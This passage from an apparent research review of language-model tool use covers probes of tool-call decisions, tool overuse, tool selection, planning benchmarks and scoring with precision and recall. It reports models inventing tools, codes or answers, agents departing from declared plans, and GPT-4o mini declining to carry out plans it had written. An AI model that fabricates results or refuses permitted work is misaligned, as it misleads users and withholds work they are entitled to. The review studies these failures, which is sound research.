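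In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. On problems that a model solved at least half the time unaided, access to tools lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 99.3% to 95.0% and Gemini 3's from 98.0% to 86.5%. On the harder problems, it raised Gemini 3's accuracy from 11.9% to 62.9%. Part of each change is probably a selection effect. A problem counts as easy because the unaided runs went well, so new runs would tend to go slightly worse even without tools. GPT-5.2 also made only about one call per ten easy problems, so some of its drop may come from the tool instructions in the prompt rather than from the calls.

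### Recognising a need and acting on it

A model might fail to call a tool it needs because it doesn't recognise the need, or because it recognises the need but doesn't act on it. Cheng and colleagues tried to tell these two causes apart by looking inside the models. They call the step from recognition to action the "execution stage", but in this report's terms it is part of meta-level reasoning, not execution, because the model is only issuing the call and no tool has run yet.

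As a language model reads a question, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these lists. It multiplies each number in the hidden state **h** by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts "yes" if

**w** · **h** + *b* > 0,

where **w** is the list of weights and *b* is a constant.

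Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. They scored both on held-out questions using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing. On arithmetic, both probes passed 0.4 in many layers of most models. On TruthfulQA, the call probe still did well, but the need probe passed 0.4 far less often.

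A probe's weights also define a direction, and moving a hidden state in that direction makes a "yes" from the probe more likely. If the models based their calls directly on need, the direction for needing a tool and the direction for calling one should be similar. They were partly similar in some middle layers, but nearly at right angles in the late layers at the end of the question, where the model settles on its next word. In Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, their cosine similarity there was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means a right angle.

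Finally, Cheng and colleagues followed each question through both stages, treating the need probe's output as the model's own recognition. In most mismatches, the probe was right about whether a tool was needed, but the model did the opposite. They conclude that the main problem is a "knowing-doing gap", in which models often recognise that they need a tool but don't call one.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence, partly because the right angle between the probe directions is less surprising than it sounds. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, and whether the models needed a tool had little to do with whether they called it. On arithmetic, the Matthews correlation between needing the calculator and calling it, computed from the counts, was 0.22 for Qwen3-8B and −0.07 for Llama-3.2-3B. Probes for two nearly unrelated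 things tend to have nearly unrelated directions, so the angle may largely reflect the mismatch between need and use.

A bigger problem is treating the probe's output as something the model knows. The researchers trained the probe on the correct answers about need, while the model had no such training for its calls. A more accurate probe places more mismatches in the second stage, and a perfect probe would place all of them there, whatever the model recognised. The probe may also rely on something simpler than self-knowledge. Long expressions and large numbers make arithmetic harder, and a probe could predict need fairly well from these features alone. Cheng and colleagues suggest that need is easier to detect in arithmetic because the difficulty shows in the expression.

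A well-known limit of probing is that it can show that information is present in a network, but not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review, warns that it is not obvious what a successful probe shows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also urges caution about drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

Changing the hidden state is a stronger test. When Cheng and colleagues pushed it along the call direction, they corrected between 66% and 100% of the wrong decisions, depending on the model, the task and the type of error, so that direction does affect calls. They did not run this test on the need direction, arguing that no output reveals what a model believes. But checking whether a push along the need direction changes the model's calls would at least show whether they depend on that information.

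The results differ when the models are asked directly. Cheng and colleagues had each model say whether a tool was necessary before it answered a question, and these replies correlated only weakly with actual need (a Matthews correlation of at most 0.23). Llama-3.1-8B said "no" to every TruthfulQA question. The models then mostly acted in line with their replies, although Qwen3-4B contradicted its own on 36% of TruthfulQA questions. If recognition is measured by what a model says about itself, most of the failure is in recognition. However, asking changed 18% to 49% of the models' decisions, so their replies may not reflect what happens when they aren't asked.

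Zeng and colleagues also blame poor self-assessment. They estimated what each model knew by collecting 1,024 unaided answers to each question, and found that models didn't call tools less often on questions they knew well. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions it nearly always got right. But this pattern fits either account, since a model would make the same calls whether it misjudged its knowledge or ignored it.

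A model's written reasoning may not determine whether it calls a tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a linear probe could sometimes predict, before the model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. Pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the chain of thought often justified the new decision. The reasons a model gives for a call are therefore weak evidence of why it made the call.

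The safer conclusion is that the models' hidden states contain information about whether a tool is needed, but their tool calls don't reflect it. A developer can use this information directly, even if the model never "knew" anything.

### Improving the decision

Cheng and colleagues did this with software that forced a call when the need probe predicted a need and blocked one otherwise. On new arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B's mismatch fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. On TruthfulQA, where the probe was weaker, it fell only from 30.5% to 19.9%.

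Fewer mismatches don't guarantee better answers. Wu and colleagues trained similar classifiers to predict need. When one of these classifiers controlled its searches, GPT-OSS-120B's score for its descriptions rose from 0.72 to 0.76, and its search rate rose from 30% to 72%. But Mistral-Small-3.1-24B's score on math problems with large numbers fell from 0.51 to 0.43 when the classifier made it use the calculator more. Wu and colleagues were less successful at predicting whether a call would help. Need depends only on the model and the question, whereas the benefit also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it.

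*Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MeCo, an earlier method that also uses the model's hidden states. MeCo first records hidden states under pairs of contrasting instructions, one asking for good self-assessment and one for poor, and uses the main direction of difference within the pairs as a probe. The model then answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it needs a tool, and the probe scores that first word. Correct "Yes" answers tend to score higher than incorrect ones, while correct "No" answers tend to score lower, so MeCo sets a separate threshold for each word to catch answers that are probably wrong.

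On Metatool, a benchmark of 1,040 questions, MeCo raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B's tool-use decisions from 58.3% to 74.0% when the prompt contained no examples. Adjusting the threshold on the model's probability of saying "Yes" gave only 62.7%. After Li and colleagues trained the model on 4,000 examples of such decisions, it reached 80.8% without MeCo and 82.3% with it, so ordinary training provided most of the gain. Metatool gives each question the same label for every model, so MeCo's results show better agreement with a general judgement of which questions need tools, not with what Llama-3-8B in particular can do.

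SMART changes the model instead of overruling it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, define the tool overuse rate as

*O* = *α* × *β*,

where *α* is the share of questions that the model can answer without tools and *β* is the share of those on which it calls one anyway. With Cheng and colleagues' stricter test of what a model can answer, Qwen3-8B's rate on arithmetic would be 0.856 × 0.446 = 0.38, the same 38% as in the table above. Qian and colleagues found a rate above 50% for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K.

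To reduce tool overuse, Qian and colleagues built a training set of more than 3,000 questions that mix easy and hard parts, such as a fact that rarely changes and one that needs a search. GPT-4o split each question into steps, marked which ones needed a tool and wrote a reason for each choice. The researchers then trained five Llama and Mistral models on these solutions. On average, tool use fell by 24% and performance rose by 37% relative to the best alternative they tested.

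These averages combine very different results. In mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B's calls fell from 1.93 to 0.88 per question and its accuracy rose from 51.0% to 54.8%, but it scored 53.0% with no tools. Mistral-Small's calls also halved, but its accuracy fell from 76.0% to 69.8%. The largest gains came from vague requests, where the "tool" was a question to the user and four of the five models made more calls. The training also used the same labels for models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, so it couldn't teach each model its own limits.

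Training rewards may cause some of the overuse. Zeng and colleagues found that a model's tool calls rose by 65% during reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. This reward doesn't penalize unnecessary calls, so a model could learn to overuse tools even if it judges its own knowledge accurately. When the researchers also rewarded efficiency, unnecessary calls fell by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy.

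### Choosing among tools

Once a model has decided to call a tool, most systems use whichever tool the model rates as most likely. Alazraki and Rei (2024) noticed in *Meta-Reasoning Improves Tool Use in Large Language Models* that when this choice was wrong, the model had often rated the right tool only slightly lower. Their system, TECTON, therefore collects several candidates and has the model choose among them.

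TECTON adds a small trained component to Llama 3 8B that can name mathematical operations as tools. At each point in a line of the solution, TECTON looks at the five most likely next tokens and keeps any that are tools. The model fills in the arguments, and software runs every candidate and discards those that fail. TECTON then switches off the added component, and the original model reviews the remaining candidates. Depending on the version, it either picks from a lettered list or continues the solution with the candidates as hints.

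The lettered version had a problem unrelated to mathematics, because the model favoured certain letters whatever they stood for. Alazraki and Rei measured this bias by shuffling the options and averaging the probability that each letter received. They then corrected each probability:

corrected probability = *p* + 1/*n* − *B*,

where *p* is the model's probability for a letter, *n* is the number of options and *B* is the letter's average. If "A" averages 0.5 among four options, for example, it loses 0.25.

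On problems that need several operations, TECTON solved 17.6% with lettered options and 20.6% with hints. ToolkenGPT, a similar system that takes the most likely tool, solved 10.3%. Without the correction for letter bias, the lettered version solved only 8.8%. On one set of grade-school problems with large numbers, the lettered version solved 50.7%, slightly more than ToolkenGPT's 48.4%, while the version with hints solved 45.8%. These are low scores from a small 2024 model, but they show that a model's first choice of tool can be worse than the choice it makes after comparing options.

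TECTON also reverses the usual order, because software carries out the object-level computation for every candidate before the model has finished the meta-level choice. This is harmless for arithmetic, but it would not be for tools that send emails or make payments.

The choice of tool, like the decision to call one, shows up in the hidden state before the model writes it. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes averaging a model's hidden states over a few requests for each tool. Adding the difference between two tools' averages to the hidden state switched the model from one tool to the other in 56% to 78% of test pairs, across eight models.

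### When no suitable tool exists

Sometimes the right decision is to call no tool and admit that the request is impossible. Yin, Sha and colleagues found in *The Reasoning Trap* (ACL 2026) that training a model to reason better can make it worse at this. For each of 296 tools, they wrote a request that only that tool could fulfil, then withheld the tool. The model had either no tools or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another language model judged whether the reply invented a tool, misused the irrelevant one or made up an answer.

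Qwen2.5-7B failed on 34.8% of requests with no tool and 54.7% with an irrelevant one. Yin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train it on tool-use problems in two ways:

| | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

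Yin and colleagues attribute the jump to the reasoning step, since the two kinds of training were otherwise the same. But the model that reasoned also learned the training task much better. Solving those problems required the tools provided, so the training never rewarded the model for not calling a tool, and better learning may have strengthened its habit of calling them. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because training the model only on math problems, without tools, also increased failures.

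The effect was much smaller in some larger models. Turning on the "thinking" mode of Qwen3-32B raised failures from 5.1% to 8.8% with no tool, and from 46.6% to 50.7% with an irrelevant one. The thinking version of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, failed 4.4% of the time with no tool and 21.3% with an irrelevant one, compared with 1.0% and 15.5% for the standard version. The effect had the same direction in every pair of models compared, but the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the results don't show that better reasoning must have this effect.

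Telling the trained Qwen2.5-7B not to use tools it didn't have only reduced its failure rate when it had no tool from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training it to prefer honest refusals reduced that rate to 55.8%, but its score on the tool-use task fell from 0.45 to 0.34. The original training had raised its score on a separate test of multi-step tool calling from 13.6% to 23.5%. The model had become better at using tools and worse at recognising when it had none, so a benchmark that always supplies the right tool would have shown only the improvement.

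## Scoring plans and tool calls against what a question requires

A multi-step question requires a series of decisions about tools. One way to score the series as a whole is to have the model write out its plan and ask people whether it makes sense. Another is to list the tool calls that the question requires and compare them with the calls that the model makes. The Edinburgh group that built FRANK tried the first method and then the second.

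### Asking people to rate plans

In the earlier of their two papers, Ferguson and colleagues tested four small models from 2024 without any tools: Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini. The questions came from four datasets, including GSM8K (school maths problems), HotpotQA (Wikipedia questions) and StrategyQA. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that don't reveal the steps needed to answer them, such as "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?"

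The researchers made the fourth dataset themselves and called it Franklin, short for FRANK Library of Ideal Narratives. It contains 400 questions of the kind FRANK handles, each with a step-by-step account of how FRANK would break it down. One question asks for the urban population, in 2027, of the Western European country that had the lowest GDP in 2011. To answer it, a model has to compare the countries' GDPs, pick the lowest and extrapolate that country's urban population to 2027.

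The researchers drew 64 questions from each dataset and ran two studies. In the first, they prompted the model to answer the question. In the second, they prompted it to write a plan without answering, then used a follow-up prompt to have it carry out the plan. Four models and four datasets gave 4 × 4 × 64 = 1,024 responses per study. For each study, 256 people rated 16 responses each, or four ratings per response. The raters indicated how strongly they agreed with statements such as "The response takes a rational approach to answering the question", and the researchers used the majority view.

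On Franklin, the results were:

| | Rational approach | No answer when asked directly | No answer after planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95% | 88% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 80% | 5% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 95% | 75% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 53% | 100% |

Ratings for the approach were similar on the other datasets, never below 81% for any model. The share of missing answers varied much more. When asked directly, Llama 3.1 8B gave no answer to 69% of the HotpotQA questions but only 8% of the GSM8K ones. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that the models could imitate meta-level reasoning consistently but lacked the object-level ability to answer many of the questions. The ratings support the claim about meta-level reasoning, at least as far as readers can judge a plan, but these figures give weaker support to the claim about object-level ability.

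### Missing answers are not wrong answers

The "answer failure rate" in the study is the share of responses in which the raters didn't find an attempted answer. A wrong answer counts as a success. Ferguson and colleagues chose this measure to get an upper bound on what the models could do. Llama 3.1 8B attempted 95% of the Franklin questions after planning, so its accuracy can't have been above 95% but could have been anywhere below that.

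They also checked a small sample of answers by hand and found several kinds of error. One response attributed a figure for Hawaii's 2017 population to the World Bank, which has no such figure. Another gave Togo's 2020 population as 8.43 million, when the source has 8,442,580. A third gave 12,600,000 × (1 − 0.002) as 12,492,000, when it is 12,574,800. Responses with these mistakes could still count as containing an answer, so the drop in Llama's missing answers from 80% to 5% shows that it attempted more answers after writing a plan, but doesn't show whether they were accurate.

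A missing answer can also come from a refusal rather than a failed calculation. GPT-4o mini wrote a clear plan for 88% of the Franklin questions, but declined to carry out its plans and answered none of the questions. Ferguson and colleagues suspect that safety restrictions OpenAI had added were the cause. But after planning, GPT-4o mini left only 2% of GSM8K questions unanswered, compared with 66% on HotpotQA and 72% on StrategyQA. It had answered nearly all of the HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions when asked directly.

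A simpler explanation also fits this pattern. GSM8K problems contain every number needed to solve them, while plans for the other datasets are likely to include looking something up, which the model had no tool to do. The follow-up prompt also asked for the most up-to-date information. If GPT-4o mini declined for these reasons, its refusals were more accurate than the invented figure for Hawaii, but they lowered its score.

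Gemma 2 doesn't accept the kind of two-part conversation that the second study used, so the researchers joined the two instructions into one prompt that told the model both not to answer and to answer. That may be why its share of missing answers on GSM8K rose from 5% to 19% when it planned first.

### Plausible plans that don't work

The raters read the plans, but nobody ran them. Kambhampati's *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) had already objected to this sort of evidence. Kambhampati divides planning into knowing what actions exist, what they require and what the usual recipes are, and then assembling that knowledge into a plan whose steps don't interfere with one another. A model trained on most of the web has plenty of this knowledge, which alone can make a wedding plan look complete, because no one intends to execute it line by line. Kambhampati claims that many papers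 mistook such general knowledge for executable plans.

The Franklin question shows how this could happen. "Get the 2011 GDP of each Western European country, find the lowest, and project its urban population to 2027" is a rational approach by ordinary standards. But if the source has no GDP figure for one small country, the plan either stops or picks the wrong country. A reader who doesn't know the data has no reason to give the plan a lower score.

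In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) tested language models on planning puzzles where a program can check every step. In Blocksworld, for example, the model has to rearrange three to five coloured blocks by moving one at a time, and it can't move a block that has another on top. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, wrote a working plan for 34% of these puzzles and averaged about 12% across all their domains. They then renamed the actions and objects in the Blocksworld puzzles, which doesn't affect which plans work. GPT-4's score fell to 4% when the new names were misleading words and 2% when they were random strings. They concluded that it was matching familiar patterns instead of working out the consequences of each move.

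Readers may also judge plans too generously. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with a language-model assistant on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. Letting people edit the plan and supervise its execution helped them repair bad plans, but it didn't align their trust with whether the outcome was right. The researchers think plausible plans may have misled participants. A smaller exploratory study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), suggests that a model can gain trust by refining its plan even if its planning hasn't improved.

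The results for GPT-4 no longer describe what the best models can do. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks of this formal kind, much harder than the old ones, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. A program again checked the plans, and the models had no tools. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20. GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best of three specialised planning programs. When random strings replaced the names in the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 and GPT-5 solved 152. Gemini sometimes recognised the underlying puzzle anyway, but in the four domains that it never recognised, it solved only a few fewer tasks than with the original names. The specialised programs still need far less computation, typically seconds on a single processor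 core.

Language models can therefore write executable plans, but a plan that looks sensible can still fail completely. In Cudlenco, Masala and Leordeanu (2026), *Authoring for Living Worlds*, GPT-5 wrote scripts for scenes with several characters, for a video-game engine to act out. It worked through six fixed stages, from the concept to the detailed actions. The 50 stories were coherent and the characters had believable motives, but the engine couldn't run any of them. Of the 45 scripts GPT-5 finished, 21 broke a rule about the state of the world, for instance by seating a character who was already sitting down. Some scripts called for a laptop in a living room, where the game has none. GPT-5 broke rules that the prompt stated word for word.

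Cudlenco and colleagues then gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, a set of more than 30 tools that checked each action against the state of the game as the model added it. This time 20 of 25 scripts ran, and the other five crashed or stalled in the engine. The two tests used different stories, models and designs, so they don't isolate the effect of the checks. But the cheaper model did far better, which makes it unlikely that GPT-5 failed for lack of general ability.

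The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Corrêa and colleagues gave each model a short, complete list of the possible actions and their conditions. The game's list runs to 14,000 lines, so each stage received only a selection, and what was allowed changed with every action. How far a reader can trust a plausible plan depends on which kind of task it is for, and a rating of the plan's rationality doesn't include that.

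Another reason to look past the written plan is that a system may not follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) examined agents that first declared a plan and then acted one step at a time in a ReAct loop. Across three benchmarks, only 22% to 45% of runs kept the declared plan's structure. Enforcing this structure in software raised success on ALFWorld's household tasks from 48% to 92%, so the departures were often harmful.

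### Essential actions

In the World Bank test, Ferguson and colleagues score the tool calls themselves. They wrote 20 question templates, such as where a country ranks on some measure within its region, whether one region has a higher average than another, and what share of a region's total comes from one country. The templates have slots for 248 countries and territories, 22 regions, 94 measures and 20 years, so each can produce from about a thousand to about a hundred million questions. GPT-4.1 reworded the World Bank's names for its measures so the questions would sound natural.

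For each template, the researchers wrote by hand a sequence of calls to the same 22 tools the model gets. Running that sequence on a particular question produces the correct answer and a list of essential actions, which are the tool calls needed to guarantee a correct answer to that question. The software then records every call the model makes as it works on the question.

Two numbers compare the record with the list:

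precision = essential actions taken ÷ tool calls made,

recall = essential actions taken ÷ essential actions required.

Ferguson and colleagues score tool calls by precision, which is low when a model makes many useless calls, and recall, which is low when it skips required steps. They use the standard definitions from information retrieval but modify the counting so that trivial differences don't matter. Asking whether 5 is less than 8 counts the same as asking whether 8 is greater than 5, and any keyword search that finds the right measure counts. A call repeated with the same arguments earns credit only once, and each repeat counts as a wasted call. They don't count calls that record a thought or submit the final answer.

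The list is unordered, so a model can fetch the countries and the measure in either order without penalty. Some calls must still come first, because a model can't retrieve a figure without the codes that earlier calls return.

### A worked example

Suppose that an invented region has three countries, and the question is what the highest secondary school enrolment rate among them was in 2017. There are seven essential actions: search for the measure, get its code, get the codes of the countries in the region, fetch three figures and take the maximum. A model might proceed like this:

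| Call | Result | Essential action? |
|---|---|---|
| Get the code for "secondary school enrolment rate" | Error: no measure has that name | No |
| Search for "secondary", "school", "enrolment" | A list with the official name | Yes |
| Get the code for the official name | The code | Yes |
| Get the countries in the region | Three country codes | Yes |
| Get the first country's figure for 2017 | 91 | Yes |
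| Get the second country's figure for 2017 | 98 | Yes |
| Get the third country's figure for 2017 | 95 | Yes |

The model picks 98 as the largest of the three and submits it without calling the maximum tool, and the answer is right. Six of its seven calls were essential, so its precision is 6/7. It took six of the seven essential actions, so its recall is also 6/7, or about 0.86.

Neither loss reflects much of a mistake. The first call was a guess that cost one turn and led the model straight to the search tool. The missing call was a comparison of three two-digit numbers. But other runs on the same question would score very differently in relation to how good they were:

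| What the model does | Precision | Recall | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses a name, then picks the maximum by eye | 6/7 | 6/7 | Right |
| Makes the six look-ups, then calls the mean tool | 6/7 | 6/7 | Wrong |
| Takes all seven actions, then fetches the figures again to check | 7/10 | 7/7 | Right |
| Fetches one figure for 2016, then takes the maximum | 5/7 | 5/7 | Right or wrong |

The model in the second row misunderstood what the question requires, a clear failure of meta-level reasoning, but it gets the same scores as the model that made no real error. In the last row, one wrong year makes the model miss two essential actions, because the list it passes to the maximum tool then also contains a wrong value. The answer may still be right if neither the wrong figure nor the one it replaced is the largest.

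### Results for eight models

Ferguson and colleagues ran eight models on 400 questions, 20 from each template. All were small or mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't indicate what the strongest current models can do. The first column gives the share of questions on which at least one tool call returned an error.

| | Any faulty call | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
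| Qwen 3 32B | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Apart from Llama 3.3 70B, the models mostly called the right tools, and Ferguson and colleagues infer that these models are good at meta-level reasoning on this task. Llama tended to invent codes for the World Bank's measures instead of looking them up, and then kept using the invented codes in later calls. Size was a poor predictor of performance, since Qwen 3 4B beat a Llama model more than 17 times larger. Ferguson and colleagues suspect that Qwen did better because it writes out long reasoning before acting, but they haven't tested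 this.

The scores for tool calls don't rank the models in the same order as accuracy. Mistral Small has the highest recall but answers fewer questions correctly than Qwen 3 32B. Qwen 3 14B has clearly better precision and somewhat better recall than Qwen 3 4B, but about the same accuracy. Matching the essential actions well evidently isn't enough to get the right answer, since a model can still misuse the results or submit the wrong thing.

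A model can also answer correctly without taking all the essential actions. If every correct answer had come with all of them, average recall would be at least as high as accuracy, but for Qwen 3 32B it is lower, 0.81 against 0.84. For Llama the gap is larger, 0.28 against 0.39. Even if its wrong answers included no essential actions, its correct answers included at most 72% of theirs on average (0.28 ÷ 0.39). Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. Qwen more likely did some sums and comparisons in its own text rather than with tools, which Ferguson and colleagues give as a main cause of lower recall.

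### Examples, errors and missing calculators

Ferguson and colleagues changed the set-up in two ways to find out what limited accuracy. First, they showed the models one or three sample uses of every tool, with random arguments. The samples showed what a valid call looks like but not how to solve a question. Accuracy hardly changed for six of the eight models, but with three samples it fell from 0.60 to 0.53 for Qwen 3 4B and from 0.39 to 0.28 for Llama. Faulty calls became rarer for most models but more than doubled for Qwen 3 14B. Fewer faulty calls didn't lead to more right answers, so the format of the calls wasn't the main obstacle.

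One reason may be that the models could recover from errors. GPT-4.1 Mini made a faulty call on 53% of the questions and answered 70% correctly, so on at least 23% of the questions (0.53 + 0.70 − 1) it made a faulty call, read the error message and still reached the right answer. For Qwen 3 4B the minimum is 27%.

Ferguson and colleagues also compared accuracy on questions with and without a faulty call. They report that five of the eight models used error messages productively, and that Llama was more accurate when it had triggered one. This doesn't mean that errors help, because the two groups contain different questions. An error message also warns the model of a mistake, while a wrong but valid code gives no warning.

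The second change was to remove the 13 arithmetic tools and tell the models to do the calculations themselves, while data lookup worked as before. Accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.74 for Qwen 3 32B, and by more for some other models. If Qwen's plans stayed the same and it gained no new correct answers, it did the calculations correctly by itself on about 88% (0.74 ÷ 0.84) of the questions it had answered correctly with the tools.

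This result comes closest of any in the two papers to measuring object-level computation separately, because the questions and data stay the same and only the calculation tools are removed. Those tools also sorted, ranked, counted and compared, so the result covers more than arithmetic. The prompt also told the models not to round, which is demanding when a question needs the average of a dozen large figures. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that language models are still severely limited at basic mathematics. The best of the eight mid-sized models lost 10 points, which seems to me too small a loss to support such a general conclusion.

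### What counts as a planning fault

In the worked example, the model lost recall because it compared three numbers without a tool. Its plan was sound, since it had understood that the question called for a maximum, but the measure still counts the missing call as weak meta-level reasoning. Ferguson and colleagues defend this by pointing out that their prompt instructs the model to use a tool whenever one can help. On that reading, recall partly measures whether the model follows instructions, which is different from whether it knows what a question requires. There are still good reasons to want the model to follow this instruction, since a tool call leaves a record that someone can check.

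Separate recall scores for data and for arithmetic would remove much of the confusion. A model can compare three numbers without a tool, but it needs one to read a file, and Ferguson and colleagues never saw a model invent a figure instead of calling the retrieval tool. In the example, recall would be 6/6 for data and 0/1 for arithmetic. The run that called the mean tool would get the same two scores, so someone would still have to check whether a run skipped the arithmetic call or made the wrong one.

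Precision also penalises exploration. Ferguson and colleagues report that models often guessed a measure's name, got an error and only then searched. This is inefficient, but a correct guess would have saved a step, and a model new to a database can only learn what is in it by trying things. Fetching a figure twice also lowers precision, even when the check is worthwhile. Training a model to maximise precision would therefore teach it not to explore or check its work.

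### More than one route

The list of essential actions also assumes that each question has one main route to its answer. Ferguson and colleagues made this nearly true by removing measures such as agricultural land as a percentage of land area, which a model could either look up or calculate from two areas. They call the calculation valid but didn't build it into the test. The remaining routes differ mainly in the size of their steps. If the worked example had asked for a mean, a model that added and divided instead of calling the "mean" tool would have scored a precision of 6/8 rather than 7/7. They suggest allowing several routes in future work.

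Other scoring methods already allow for several valid routes to an answer. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating models and agents, accepts a reference that lists several routes and pairs the model's calls with the reference calls to maximize the number of matches. Someone still has to write down the routes, and Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, consider it impractical to list them all. Their method uses no reference and judges each step against the evidence gathered in earlier steps.

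A developer can also check the outcome instead of the steps. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to testing coding agents, recommends this for complex tasks, where a model may take an unexpected but correct path. But outcome checks are sometimes wrong too. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts read the full records of 496 runs on four tool-use benchmarks, and the experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts. In one case, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without starting a return. The agent passed because an unchanged database was the correct final state for the benchmark.

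In another case, the agent took all five expected actions and correctly told a customer that the remaining flights cost $708. It was still marked wrong because the reference answer, $1,628, included flights that the customer had asked to cancel. Using a language model as the judge didn't solve the problem either. On one benchmark with such a judge, 23 runs of the same set-up scored from 57.9% to 76.8%, although some of that spread came from the agent behaving differently each time.

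Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend scoring tool calls, task completion and the final outcome separately. The World Bank test does part of this by reporting accuracy alongside precision and recall. A correct answer with a recall of 6/7 is a reason to read the record of the run before deciding that the model planned badly.

### Easy questions with instructions attached

Ferguson and colleagues acknowledge that their questions aren't hard. None needs specialist knowledge or contains a trick. The prompt also settles several meta-level decisions by telling the model that no question can be answered in one step, that it must break the question down, and that it must use a tool if one can help. The tools' names reveal more of the plan, since a tool that lists the countries in a region suggests splitting regions into countries. High precision and recall under these conditions show that a model can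 assemble a familiar kind of plan from parts made for the purpose, but they are weaker evidence that it could find a plan for a question whose structure is unclear.

The published scores also cover only questions with complete data. The dataset has a separate group of questions that are unanswerable because figures are missing, and the researchers mention a third kind, in which only some countries in a region have data. A model would then have to decide whether an average over those countries still answers the question, and no fixed list of essential actions could settle that.

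## Measuring execution when the plan is supplied

When Ferguson and colleagues removed the arithmetic tools from the World Bank test, the models still had to plan, so a wrong answer could come from either the planning or the arithmetic. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed the planning instead by giving models every step of a long, simple task. They then measured how far each model got before making a mistake.

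### A running total

The model starts with a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the new total. Suppose "drive" is 37, "alone" is −12 and "adult" is 58. If these words arrive one per turn, in that order, the correct totals are 37, 25 and 83.

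The words serve as the plan, because they specify what to look up and the operation is always addition. The dictionary supplies all the facts, so the model has only object-level computation left to do.

Sinha and colleagues score the answers by turn accuracy and task accuracy. Turn accuracy is the share of turns on which the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake up to a given turn. A model that answers 37, 26 and 84 updates its total incorrectly on the second turn and correctly on the third, but its run counts as failed from the second turn onwards.

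### What a constant error rate predicts

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, that this probability never changes, that mistakes on different steps are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing *t* steps without error is then *p*^*t*. The horizon *H* is the length at which this chance falls to a chosen success rate *s*. Solving *p*^*H* = *s* gives

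*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

A model with a step accuracy of 0.99 has a horizon of 69 steps at a 50% success rate, and raising the accuracy to 0.999 extends the horizon to 693 steps. A single-step benchmark would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, although the model could now complete tasks ten times as long. The paper's title calls this an illusion because progress can look slow on short tasks while the length of task a model can finish grows quickly.

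Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, and their own experiments show that its assumptions fail.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The first experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model received one word per turn and had to give the total without written reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, yet the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A constant step accuracy of about 95.5% would produce that horizon, so later steps must have been less accurate than the first.

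Part of the difference is that the first step is easier. The total starts at zero, so the model only has to copy a number from the dictionary. But turn accuracy also kept falling over later turns, when every step required the same kind of addition.

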